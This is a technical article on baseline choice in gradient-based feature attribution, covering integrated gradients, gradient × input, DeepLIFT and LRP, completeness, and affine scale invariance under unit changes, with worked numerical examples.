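# Baseline choice and affine invariance in gradient-based attribution for neural networks

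## What a baseline is and why attribution methods need one

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. A trained network computes a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, whose entries are features such as pixel intensities or laboratory values, and returns a number $f(x)$, such as the score for the class "goldfinch". An attribution assigns each feature a number that represents how much it contributed to $f(x)$. Gradient-based methods compute these numbers from the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, which any deep-learning library can compute efficiently.

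Most of these methods also need a second input to compare with, the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a vector of contributions to the prediction at $x$ relative to a baseline input $x'$. Their reason is that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they consider, at least tacitly, what would have happened without it. The baseline represents the absence of the cause. Attribution then means dividing the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the $n$ features. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, observe that there are infinitely many ways to do this, and each method is a rule for picking one.

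### The gradient, and where it fails

The plain gradient is the vector of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the input, and it needs no baseline. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate what it measures with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so an extra unit in the second investment adds almost ten times as much as an extra unit in the first. This is enough for someone who only wants to know where to invest the next unit of money. But if the person holds 1,000 in the first and 50 in the second, the first accounts for 1,050 of the predicted capital and the second for 500. Both answers are correct. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution, because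 it describes tiny changes around the input, and $(1050, 500)$ a global one, because it describes the effect of each feature against a baseline, here owning nothing.

In a nonlinear model the gradient can miss a feature altogether. Take the one-variable function

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z),$$

which Sundararajan and colleagues use as their counterexample. It climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1 and there is no other feature to take the credit. This is saturation, and it is not a peculiarity of toy functions. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an interactive article in the journal Distill, plots the output of the image classifier Inception V4 on a series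 of images between a baseline and a real photograph. The Distill article's curve for the correct class rises early and then flattens, so that by the time the full photograph is in place the output hardly changes.

Switching features off one at a time can also miss their contributions when the output saturates. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) give the example of a small network with two inputs whose output stops increasing once their sum reaches 1. At $(1, 1)$ the gradient is zero, and setting either input to 0 does not change the output, because the other input keeps it at its maximum.

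### From gradient × input to integrated gradients

The simplest repair is to multiply each derivative by the feature's value, which gives gradient × input:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a linear model, gradient × input is the product of each coefficient and its input value. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the method implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros, although none appears in the formula. A first-order Taylor expansion around $x$ shows why. It gives $f(0) \approx f(x) - \sum_i x_i\,\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, so the products approximately divide $f(x) - f(0)$ among the input features.

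The approximation can be very poor. On the saturated function above, gradient × input gives $2 \times 0 = 0$, no better than the gradient alone. Thresholds make the attribution too large instead. For a unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ and an $x$ just above 10, the output is barely positive, but gradient × input attributes slightly more than 10 to $x$.

Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, makes the baseline explicit and looks at the whole stretch between baseline and input:

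$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average derivative along that line, and the factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from baseline to input. For the saturated function with $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is $2 \times ½ = 1$, which equals the full change in the output.

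That the attribution equals the full change is no accident. Write $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative at that point. Integrating from 0 to 1 turns the left side into $g(1) - g(0)$ and the right side into the sum of the attributions, hence

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

This property is called completeness. A curved path would also satisfy it, but would divide the total differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line with a theorem that it is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two features that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both input and baseline.

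To illustrate the method, let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with input $(2, 3)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The line from baseline to input consists of the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$ for $0 \le \alpha \le 1$.

- The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is $3\alpha$ on the line and averages 3/2. Multiplied by the distance 2, it gives 3.
- The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, which is $2\alpha$ on the line and averages 1. Multiplied by the distance 3, it also gives 3.

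The two attributions add up to 6, which is $f(2, 3) - f(0, 0)$. Gradient × input gives 6 and 6 on the same function, which add up to 12, twice the change in output. The attributions of 3 and 3 depend on the baseline $(0, 0)$, and a different baseline would give different values.

### The finite sum, and what completeness can check

For a deep network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

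$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

With $m = 1$, the only point is the input, and with a zero baseline the sum reduces to gradient × input. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes this relation. For the product function, the sum for each feature is $3(1 + 1/m)$, which is 6 with one step, 3.15 with twenty, and 3.01 with three hundred.

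Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. More recent work on language models sometimes uses more. *XU-RS* (2026) compares a prompt with 128 references, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the remaining five. The number of steps needed depends on how sharply the gradient changes along the line. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) shows that the error in the total for sums of this type is at most $L\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 / 2m$, where $L$ caps the rate at which the gradient changes. In the product example $L$ is 1 and the squared distance is 13, so the bound is $6.5/m$, against a true error of $6/m$. For a real network $L$ is generally unknown, so the bound is more useful for showing the trend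 (twice the steps, half the error) than for choosing the number of steps.

Completeness gives users a practical way to choose $m$. They add up the computed attributions, compare the total with $f(x) - f(x')$, and raise $m$ if the gap is large. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap is exactly the numerical error of the summed integral. Errors in individual features can cancel in the sum, so a small gap does not guarantee that each attribution is accurate. For example, with a zero baseline, the exact attributions for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at $(1, 1)$ are 1 and −1. A one-step sum gives 2 and −2, twice the correct values, but the gap is still zero.

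The individual attributions are therefore worth checking too. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) does this for an image classifier, attributing the output to routes through the network instead of to pixels. From the start, the completeness error was below 1% of the output difference. The paper also used each route's value at 512 steps as an approximation of the true value. At 64 steps, the list of top routes overlapped with the 512-step list by more than 0.9 on the vast majority of 1,012 images. This comparison with a much finer run is easy to repeat, and it reveals errors that cancel out in the total.

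No number of steps, however, makes completeness a test of the baseline. The identity holds for every $x'$, sensible or absurd.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, is another widely used method that measures from a reference. It runs the network on the input and on a reference input, recording every neuron's activation both times. It then works backwards from the output and assigns each neuron a share of the change. At a nonlinearity, it replaces the derivative with the ratio of the two changes, $\Delta y/\Delta x$. On the saturated function, the input changes by 2 and the ratio is ½, so the attribution is again 1. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while IG needs dozens or hundreds. But Sundararajan and colleagues show that the chain rule fails for such ratios, so DeepLIFT, unlike IG, can give different attributions to two networks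 that compute the same function. Its attributions should also add up to the change in output, but Ancona and colleagues show that this fails in networks that multiply activations together.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP treats the output $f(x)$ as "relevance" and redistributes it backward layer by layer, typically in proportion to what each neuron contributed to the next layer, while keeping the total constant. This procedure uses no reference input, but Bach and colleagues still want contributions relative to the classifier's state of maximal uncertainty, the points $x_0$ where $f(x_0) = 0$. In the Taylor-expansion variant they discuss alongside LRP, the choice of $x_0$ is an explicit free parameter. A common version of LRP, ε-LRP,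 adds a small constant to its denominators to keep them away from zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient × input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, so the zero vector is again the implicit baseline.

### Missingness

Integrated gradients (IG) comes from cooperative game theory, where the corresponding problem is how to divide a group's joint earnings among its players. A game still has a value when some players are absent, but most networks cannot run with a feature missing. A model trained on twenty laboratory values needs all twenty as input, so some value has to stand in for any feature treated as missing.

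The Distill article uses a medical example to show how a poorly chosen baseline can produce misleading attributions. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and the user picks the zero vector as the baseline. If a patient's recorded blood sugar is 0, that feature gets an attribution of 0 because $x_i - x'_i = 0$, even though that level would be fatal. Black pixels also get zero attribution against a black baseline, even where they make up the object in the picture.

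Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up nearly all of $f(x)$. They add that a near-zero score is not enough, because one can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its "elephant" score is zero, and attributions measured from that image could reflect artefacts of the alteration. They therefore recommend that the baseline also carry no signal, and suggest a black image for object recognition.

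A network can still make predictions when its input is a black image. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) gave one to DETR, an object detector, and it returned bounding boxes and class scores. They still use the black image as the input baseline, because pixel values start at zero, and treat the network's output for it as the output baseline. This is consistent with completeness, but the attributions then explain how the output differs from the boxes and scores DETR returned for the black image. The argument from pixel values also depends on how the image is encoded. If preprocessing subtracts an average image, a vector of zeros no longer represents black.

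Some networks learn a symbol that represents missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model trained to fill in masked words. The mask comes to mean "no information at this position", and the paper uses it as the baseline. Models that predict the next word from the previous ones usually lack such a symbol.

Choosing a baseline means choosing what to compare an input with. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes that choice clear.

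### Coordinates, rankings and the user's decisions

Whether zero is a sensible baseline depends on how the data are represented. A per-feature affine map rescales and shifts each feature separately, $\tilde{x}_i = a_i x_i + c_i$ with $a_i \neq 0$. For example, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit uses $a = 1.8$ and $c = 32$. Adjusting the weights and biases of a network's first layer compensates for the conversion exactly, so every prediction stays the same. But a baseline of zero is the freezing point of water on the Celsius scale, while 0 °F is about −18 °C. An attribution method has affine scale invariance if its attributions stay the same when the same per-feature map is applied to the input, baseline and model. This guarantee holds only if the user converts the baseline along with the data.

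Users often care less about the attributions themselves than about the resulting ranking of features by importance. This ranking depends on whether the sign counts. With attributions of −6, 4 and 1, the first feature ranks last by signed value and first by absolute value. Ancona and colleagues exclude saliency maps, which show the absolute gradient, because the absolute value doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. When attributions are averaged over many inputs, it also matters whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. A feature with attribution +3 on half of the inputs and −3 on the other half averages 0 if the signs are kept and 3 if they are dropped first. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection, takes absolute values first and then averages over time, subjects and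 cross-validation folds to get one importance per EEG channel. A channel can therefore rank high whether it pushes the model towards or away from a diagnosis of depression.

Users of these methods must choose a baseline rule, which is the procedure that produces the baseline. The rule might be to use all zeros or the mean of the training data. In expected gradients, it is to draw many baselines from the data and average the resulting attributions. Users also choose the coordinates of the data (the units, the origin and any standardisation), often without noticing. They also need a way to check the result. Checking completeness and using a finer sum address numerical error. For other errors, Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between artefacts of perturbing the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method,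 so they argued from axioms instead.

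## How changing units or origin changes an attribution

Changing the units of the inputs is a way to test an attribution without knowing the right answer. If the model, converted to the new units, gives every input the same prediction as before but a different attribution, the attribution depends partly on the choice of units.

Write the per-feature affine map that converts the data as $T(x) = Dx + t$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the scale factors $a_i$ and $t$ is the vector of shifts. The converted model turns its input back into the old units and then applies the old function:

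$$\tilde f = f \circ T^{-1}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \tilde f(T(x)) = f(x).$$

### The derivation

By the chain rule, each derivative of the new model is the old one divided by the scale factor:

$$\frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial \tilde x_i}\big(T(x)\big) = \frac{1}{a_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

For example, a model that gains 1 point per degree Celsius gains about 0.56 points per degree Fahrenheit.

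Now take integrated gradients, written $\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x', f)$ to show the baseline and the model, and convert the baseline along with the input. The shift $t$ cancels in the difference $T(x) - T(x')$, so the line between the converted points is the converted line:

$$T(x') + \alpha\big(T(x) - T(x')\big) = T\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

The distance travelled by feature $i$ grows by the factor $a_i$, and the derivative at every point shrinks by the same factor. Therefore

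$$\mathrm{IG}_i\big(T(x), T(x'), \tilde f\big) = a_i(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{1}{a_i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha = \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x', f).$$

The same cancellation happens at each point of the finite sum that software computes, so the equality holds for any number of steps.

If the user instead keeps the zero vector as the baseline after the conversion, the result follows from the same equation. In the new coordinates, zero is the converted version of $T^{-1}(0)$, so

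$$\mathrm{IG}_i\big(T(x), 0, \tilde f\big) = \mathrm{IG}_i\big(x, T^{-1}(0), f\big), \qquad T^{-1}(0)_i = -\frac{t_i}{a_i}.$$

Keeping the baseline at zero after the origin moves therefore changes the baseline in the old coordinates. Zero in Fahrenheit, for example, is −17.8 °C. If preprocessing subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the zero vector is the vector of feature means. If preprocessing rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1 over the training data, the zero vector is the vector of training minima. Teams that preprocess the same data differently can all report a "zero baseline" while using different baselines.

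Gradient × input becomes

$$\tilde x_i\,\frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial \tilde x_i} = \Big(x_i + \frac{t_i}{a_i}\Big)\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

which equals the old value when $t_i = 0$ and in general differs from it otherwise. The table shows the effect of a pure rescaling and of a pure shift.

| Method | Rescaling ($\tilde x_i = a_i x_i$) | Shift ($\tilde x_i = x_i + t_i$) |
|---|---|---|
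| Plain gradient | divided by $a_i$ | unchanged |
| Gradient × input | unchanged | changes by $t_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ |
| IG, zero in every coordinate system | unchanged | as if the old baseline were $-t$ |
| IG, baseline converted with the data | unchanged | unchanged |

A derivative has units of output per unit of input, so the input's scale cancels only when the derivative is multiplied by a quantity in the input's units. Gradient × input uses the input value itself, which depends on where the scale puts zero. IG uses the difference between the input and the baseline, which stays the same when the origin moves, provided both are measured on the same scale.

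### A worked example

Suppose a model computes a discomfort score $f(\theta, h) = \theta + 0.6h$ from the temperature $\theta$ in °C and the relative humidity $h$ in per cent. At 10 °C and 40% humidity, the score is 34. In Fahrenheit, the temperature is 50, and the converted model, $(\theta_F - 32)/1.8 + 0.6h$, also gives 34. The model is linear, so the IG attribution for each input is its coefficient times its difference from the baseline.

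| | Celsius: temperature, humidity | Fahrenheit: temperature, humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, 0.6 | 0.56, 0.6 |
| IG, zero baseline | 10, 24 | 27.8, 24 |
| IG, baseline of 12 °C and 50% | −2, −6 | −2, −6 |

With a zero baseline, humidity ranks first in Celsius and temperature ranks first in Fahrenheit. The plain gradients give the reverse order on each scale. The last row uses a baseline of 12 °C and 50% humidity, which we can suppose are the training averages. In Fahrenheit the average temperature is 53.6 and the day is 3.6 degrees below it, so the temperature attribution is $-3.6/1.8 = -2$, the same as in Celsius. Humidity has the larger absolute attribution on both scales.

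Completeness holds on both scales, so checking it does not reveal the flip. The zero-baseline attributions sum to 34 in Celsius and to 51.8 in Fahrenheit, where the model's score at the baseline is −17.8.

Temperature overtakes humidity once the scale's zero lies below −14 °C. On the Kelvin scale, temperature gets an attribution of 283.15 and humidity gets 24. Zero kelvin is as natural a zero as any in physics, but it is a useless baseline for a weather model. More generally, in a linear model with coefficients $w_i$, the zero baseline gives feature $i$ the attribution $w_i(x_i + t_i/a_i)$. By choosing the shifts $t_i$, one can give every feature with a nonzero coefficient any attribution, and so rank those features in any order.

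In a nonlinear model, moving one feature's origin can also change another feature's attribution. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the zero baseline gave attributions of 3 and 3. Adding 1 to every value of $x_1$ makes the new zero correspond to $x_1 = -1$ on the original scale. On the line from $(-1, 0)$ to $(2, 3)$, $x_2$ averages 1.5, $x_1$ averages 0.5, and both features change by 3, so the attributions become 4.5 and 1.5. The second feature's attribution is halved although its scale did not change. The total is still 6, so comparing totals would not reveal the change.

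### Affine scale invariance

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, define affine scale invariance (ASI) for an attribution method $A$ as follows. For every map $T$ that rescales and shifts a single feature,

$$A(x, x', f) = A\big(T(x), T(x'), f \circ T^{-1}\big),$$

as long as the converted points lie in the range of inputs under consideration. Applying such maps one after another extends the property to any per-feature affine map. The derivation above proves that IG has it.

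The inverse in this formula is easy to get wrong. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that earlier papers printed $f \circ T$, without the inverse. The formula in Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also has the map reversed, although its example of Celsius and Fahrenheit makes the intention clear. IG will fail a software test that uses the reversed formula. If $f(\theta) = \theta$, with input 10 and baseline 0, the attribution should be 10. But the reversed model is $1.8\theta + 32$, which rises by 32.4 between the converted points 32 and 50. Users can avoid this error by first confirming that the converted model gives the old predictions on the converted data.

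The axiom comes from the economics of cost sharing. Several parties each demand some amount of a good, a function gives the total cost of meeting the demands, and a rule divides that cost among them. IG applies the Aumann–Shapley rule from this literature to a network instead of a cost function. A cost-sharing problem has an obvious starting point, zero demand from every party, so nobody needs to choose one.

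Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, extended the problem to changes between any two states. They took ASI from a 1996 manuscript on cost sharing by Sprumont and Wang. In their leading example, a firm's spending is the amount it buys times the foreign price times the exchange rate, and the task is to divide the change in spending from one quarter to the next among these three factors. Both quarters' figures are recorded data, so if the firm changes units, it naturally converts both.

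They defend the axiom on the grounds that units and zero points are often conventions. Advertisers can quote a cost per thousand views or per million, and basketball statistics give shooting accuracy as a percentage or a fraction. They argue that some quantities, such as the Reynolds number, a dimensionless measure used in fluid dynamics, don't even have a canonical reference point. Their argument seems hard to dispute when both states come from the data.

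IG can satisfy ASI and still reverse the ranking in the weather example because ASI equates the attributions for $(x, x')$ with those for $(T(x), T(x'))$. A user who keeps a zero baseline after applying $T$ is comparing $(x, 0)$ with $(T(x), 0)$, and ASI covers that comparison only if $T(0) = 0$. ASI holds for every baseline $x'$, so it does not help in choosing one.

Sun and Sundararajan warn against explaining the difference between two outputs by attributing each input against zero and subtracting, because the result depends on where the origin is. Take $x_1 x_2$ again, with inputs $r = (1, 1)$ and $s = (2, 3)$, between which the output rises by 5. Running IG directly from $r$ to $s$ gives 2 and 3, while subtracting the two zero-baseline attributions gives 2.5 and 2.5. If the origin of $x_1$ is shifted so that every value reads 1 higher, and the function is rewritten to give the same outputs,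 the direct calculation still gives 2 and 3, but the subtraction gives 3.5 and 1.5. Anyone comparing two patients, or one patient before and after treatment, should therefore use one record as the baseline for the other.

### Equivariant baseline rules

What ASI leaves open is where the baseline comes from. A baseline rule $R$ takes a dataset $X$ and returns a baseline $R(X)$. Call the rule equivariant if converting the data first and then applying the rule gives the same result as applying the rule first and then converting the baseline:

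$$R(T(X)) = T(R(X)) \quad \text{for every per-feature affine map } T.$$

A method with ASI and an equivariant rule together give attributions that don't depend on units or origin:

$$A\big(T(x), R(T(X)), f \circ T^{-1}\big) = A\big(T(x), T(R(X)), f \circ T^{-1}\big) = A\big(x, R(X), f\big).$$

For IG, the condition is also necessary for the result to hold for every model. For the model $f(x) = x_i$, the attribution of feature $i$ is $x_i - x'_i$, so any mismatch in the baseline value of that feature changes its attribution by the same amount.

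A baseline rule that returns the same vector $b$ for every dataset cannot be equivariant. Equivariance would require $a_i b_i + t_i = b_i$ for all scale factors $a_i$ and shifts $t_i$, which fails for a shift of 1 with no rescaling. So the zero baseline is not equivariant, and neither is a baseline of all ones or of 0.5 in every pixel.

The mean of the training data is equivariant (the proof is in the section on expected values). The training minimum is equivariant only if all the scale factors are positive, because a negative factor turns the smallest value into the largest. A rule can also be equivariant because it defines the baseline as a real-world quantity. For example, a baseline defined as "a body temperature of 37 °C" becomes 98.6 when the data change to Fahrenheit, provided that whoever converts the data knows what the stored number stands for.

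A baseline rule that is not equivariant is flawed because its attributions depend partly on the choice of units or origin. But equivariance is easy to satisfy, and an equivariant rule may still provide a poor comparison for the question at hand. For example, "use the seventeenth row of the training set" is an equivariant rule even if that row contains a typing error.

To test a baseline rule, we use a map $x \mapsto Dx + t$ with a substantial shift $t$, because a pure rescaling leaves a zero baseline unchanged. If the first layer computes $Wx + v$, we replace its weights with $WD^{-1}$ and its biases with $v - WD^{-1}t$. A convolutional network that pads image borders with zeros also needs its padding converted. After checking that the predictions agree, we run the baseline rule from scratch on the converted data and compare the attributions feature by feature. We don't convert the old baseline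 by hand, because IG would then be certain to pass. The published experiments that add a constant to every pixel of handwritten digits use the same method.

Retraining the model on the converted data is a different experiment. The effects of random initialisation and penalties on large weights depend on the scale of the inputs, so the retrained network will generally compute a somewhat different function from the original. Their attributions may then differ for reasons unrelated to the baseline.

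### What affine scale invariance says about the method

ASI alone doesn't rule out many attribution methods. The Shapley–Shubik method switches features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values and averages the change each switch causes over all possible orders. It only evaluates the model at points whose coordinates come from $x$ or $x'$, and the converted model has the same outputs at the converted points, so this method also has ASI. Lundstrom and colleagues add that IG averaged over a distribution of baselines has ASI too, provided the distribution is also converted.

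IG and Shapley–Shubik can disagree sharply. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $(x_1 - x'_1)^{100}(x_2 - x'_2)$, with both features at a distance of 2 from the baseline. Shapley–Shubik splits the output equally between the features, while IG gives 100/101 of it to the first. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the methods agree for all pairs of inputs and baselines exactly when the model is the sum of a function that is linear in each feature separately, such as $x_1 x_2$, and functions of single features.

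Combined with other requirements, though, ASI does single out IG. The argument concerns path methods, which replace the straight line with some other route $\gamma$ from baseline to input:

$$A^\gamma_i(x, x', f) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that any monotone path method that satisfies affine scale invariance (ASI) and preserves symmetry must be integrated gradients (IG). A path is monotone if each feature moves in only one direction from its baseline value to its final value. A method preserves symmetry if interchangeable features with equal values in both the input and the baseline get equal attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues used this property in 2017 to justify IG's straight-line path.

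If every feature differs from its baseline value, the proof can rescale and shift each feature so that the baseline becomes $(0, \dots, 0)$ and the input becomes $(1, \dots, 1)$. By ASI this leaves the attributions unchanged, so the path between these two points determines the path between any others, up to rescaling and shifting. At each of these two points all features have equal values, so symmetry applies to every pair that the model treats interchangeably. If the path left the diagonal, with feature 1 ahead of feature 2 for part of the way, one could build a small ReLU network that depends only on the product $x_1 x_2$ and changes only over that part of the path. The network treats the two features alike, but the path would give them attributions that differ by twice the area between the path and the diagonal. So the path must follow the diagonal, which becomes the straight line of IG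 in the original units.

This theorem repairs the one from 2017, which relied on symmetry alone and to which Lerma and Lucas found counterexamples in 2021. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give a compact one in an appendix to the preprint of *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*:

$$\gamma_i(\alpha) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,\alpha^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

The method preserves symmetry because two features that travel the same distance move at the same rate. When the distances differ, the path bends, and because the exponent is a squared distance, the bend depends on the units. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 0.5)$ with a zero baseline, this method gives 0.4 and 0.1. Doubling the scale of $x_2$ puts the input at $(1, 1)$ and straightens the path, so the attributions become 0.25 and 0.25. ASI rules out this dependence on units, and IG avoids it by giving 0.25 and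 0.25 in both cases.

The 2017 paper also claimed more broadly that path methods are the only methods with four properties: completeness, linearity in the model, zero attribution to features the model ignores, and equal attributions for networks that compute the same function. Lundstrom and colleagues trace this claim to a theorem about cost sharing, where costs never fall as demands rise and nobody pays a negative share. Neither restriction holds for neural networks. The theorem defines path methods as averages of monotone path methods, and Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim is false under that definition.

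The paper's counterexample is $x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 0)$. The output is 0 at both points, and the second feature has the same value in each. A path that detours through $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ gives attributions of 1 and −1. This path method satisfies all four conditions, but no average of monotone paths can produce a negative attribution here. The paper fixes this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if the output can never fall as features move from baseline to input, no feature gets a negative attribution. With that axiom in place of the assumptions about costs, the first three properties again imply that the method is an average of monotone path methods. The paper left open whether methods that are not built from paths could satisfy the original four conditions.

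Two later uniqueness claims relied on ASI and had the same gap. In 2020, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan claimed that only path methods satisfy ASI, completeness, linearity and zero attribution to ignored features. Lundstrom and colleagues respond with a method whose path goes once around the edge of the unit square and then up the diagonal, stretched to fit any input and baseline. This method has all four properties, but for $x_1 x_2^2$, which never decreases on the square, it attributes −2/3 to $x_1$ and 5/3 to $x_2$.

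Sundararajan and Najmi claimed that any method satisfying linearity and affine scale invariance (ASI) is the difference of two cost-sharing solutions. For a model with one feature, the method that returns $f(x') - f(x)$ satisfies both axioms but gets every sign wrong. ASI therefore guarantees only that a method's attributions, right or wrong, are the same in every unit. Non-decreasing positivity again rules out methods like this one.

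Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that IG is the only baseline method of any kind that satisfies linearity, completeness, ASI, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality requires that if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the feature values. They concede that this looks more sensible for investors in a common fund than for the inputs of a network. Those inputs can be quantities that are odd to add together, such as temperature and humidity. Their other two characterisations of IG do not use ASI. One compares derivatives between features, and the other starts from simple products of powers.

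The case for IG among path methods is stronger now than in 2017, but it depends on how much one values symmetry and a single path. These theorems don't strengthen the case for any particular baseline, because they all take $x'$ as given.

### Maps that bend or mix features

ASI covers affine conversions of single features, but not logarithms, which analysts often take of incomes or concentrations. Suppose the model computes $x_1 x_2$ and the features go from a baseline of $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 4)$, so that the output rises by 7. IG attributes 2.5 to the first feature and 4.5 to the second. If the model instead takes $\log x_1$ and $\log x_2$ as inputs, with the baseline converted to $(0, 0)$, IG gives 2.33 and 4.67. The two baselines represent the same state, but IG follows a different path between baseline and input, because a straight line in logarithms is a curve in the original values. Shapley–Shubik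 gives 2.5 and 4.5 in both cases because it evaluates the model only at each feature's baseline and input values. This is an advantage when the choice between raw values and logarithms is arbitrary.

Maps that combine features cause a different problem. Replace $D$ with any invertible matrix $M$, so that $T(x) = Mx + t$. Write $\delta = x - x'$ for the difference from the baseline and $\bar g$ for the average gradient on the line, so that $\mathrm{IG}_i = \delta_i \bar g_i$. Lines still go to lines, and the chain rule turns $\bar g$ into $(M^{-1})^\top \bar g$. The total survives:

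$$(M\delta)^\top (M^{-1})^\top \bar g = \delta^\top \bar g = f(x) - f(x').$$

The individual products generally do not. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ at $(1, 0)$ with a zero baseline. IG gives $(1, 0)$, as it should, because the model ignores $x_2$. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad f = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The input is now $(1/\sqrt 2, 1/\sqrt 2)$, both derivatives are $1/\sqrt 2$, and the attributions are $(1/2, 1/2)$. The baseline did not cause this change, since a rotation leaves zero fixed. Other linear combinations of the inputs can spread the attributions further apart. With $u_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $u_2 = x_1 + x_2$, the model is $u_1 - u_2$, the input becomes $(2, 1)$, and the attributions are $2$ and $-1$.

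The first feature after the rotation, $u_1$, is a blend of the original features, so there is no reason for it to get the same attribution as the original first feature, and the difference is not a flaw in IG. A change of units is different, because a temperature in Fahrenheit is still the temperature. The example shows that "the importance of feature 1" has a meaning only once someone has settled what the features are, and no choice of baseline can settle that.

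If $M$ mixes features only within groups, the sum of the attributions in each group is invariant, because $M$ then consists of separate blocks, one for each group, and the calculation for the total applies to each block. In a colour image, for example, a linear change from red, green and blue to brightness and two colour differences mixes channels only within each pixel. The attribution of each pixel, summed over its channels, therefore stays the same, and so does the ranking of pixels by that sum.

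This repair works only under three conditions. The user has to convert the baseline along with the data, as before. The user also has to add the attributions with their signs. In the example with attributions of 2 and −1, the group's total is 1, as it was before the mixing, but adding absolute values gives 3. Finally, features that are mixed together have to be in the same group. Principal component analysis replaces the features with weighted combinations of all of them, so it usually leaves a single group, the whole input, whose total is the change in output. Grouping also cannot recover how a group's total is split among its features.

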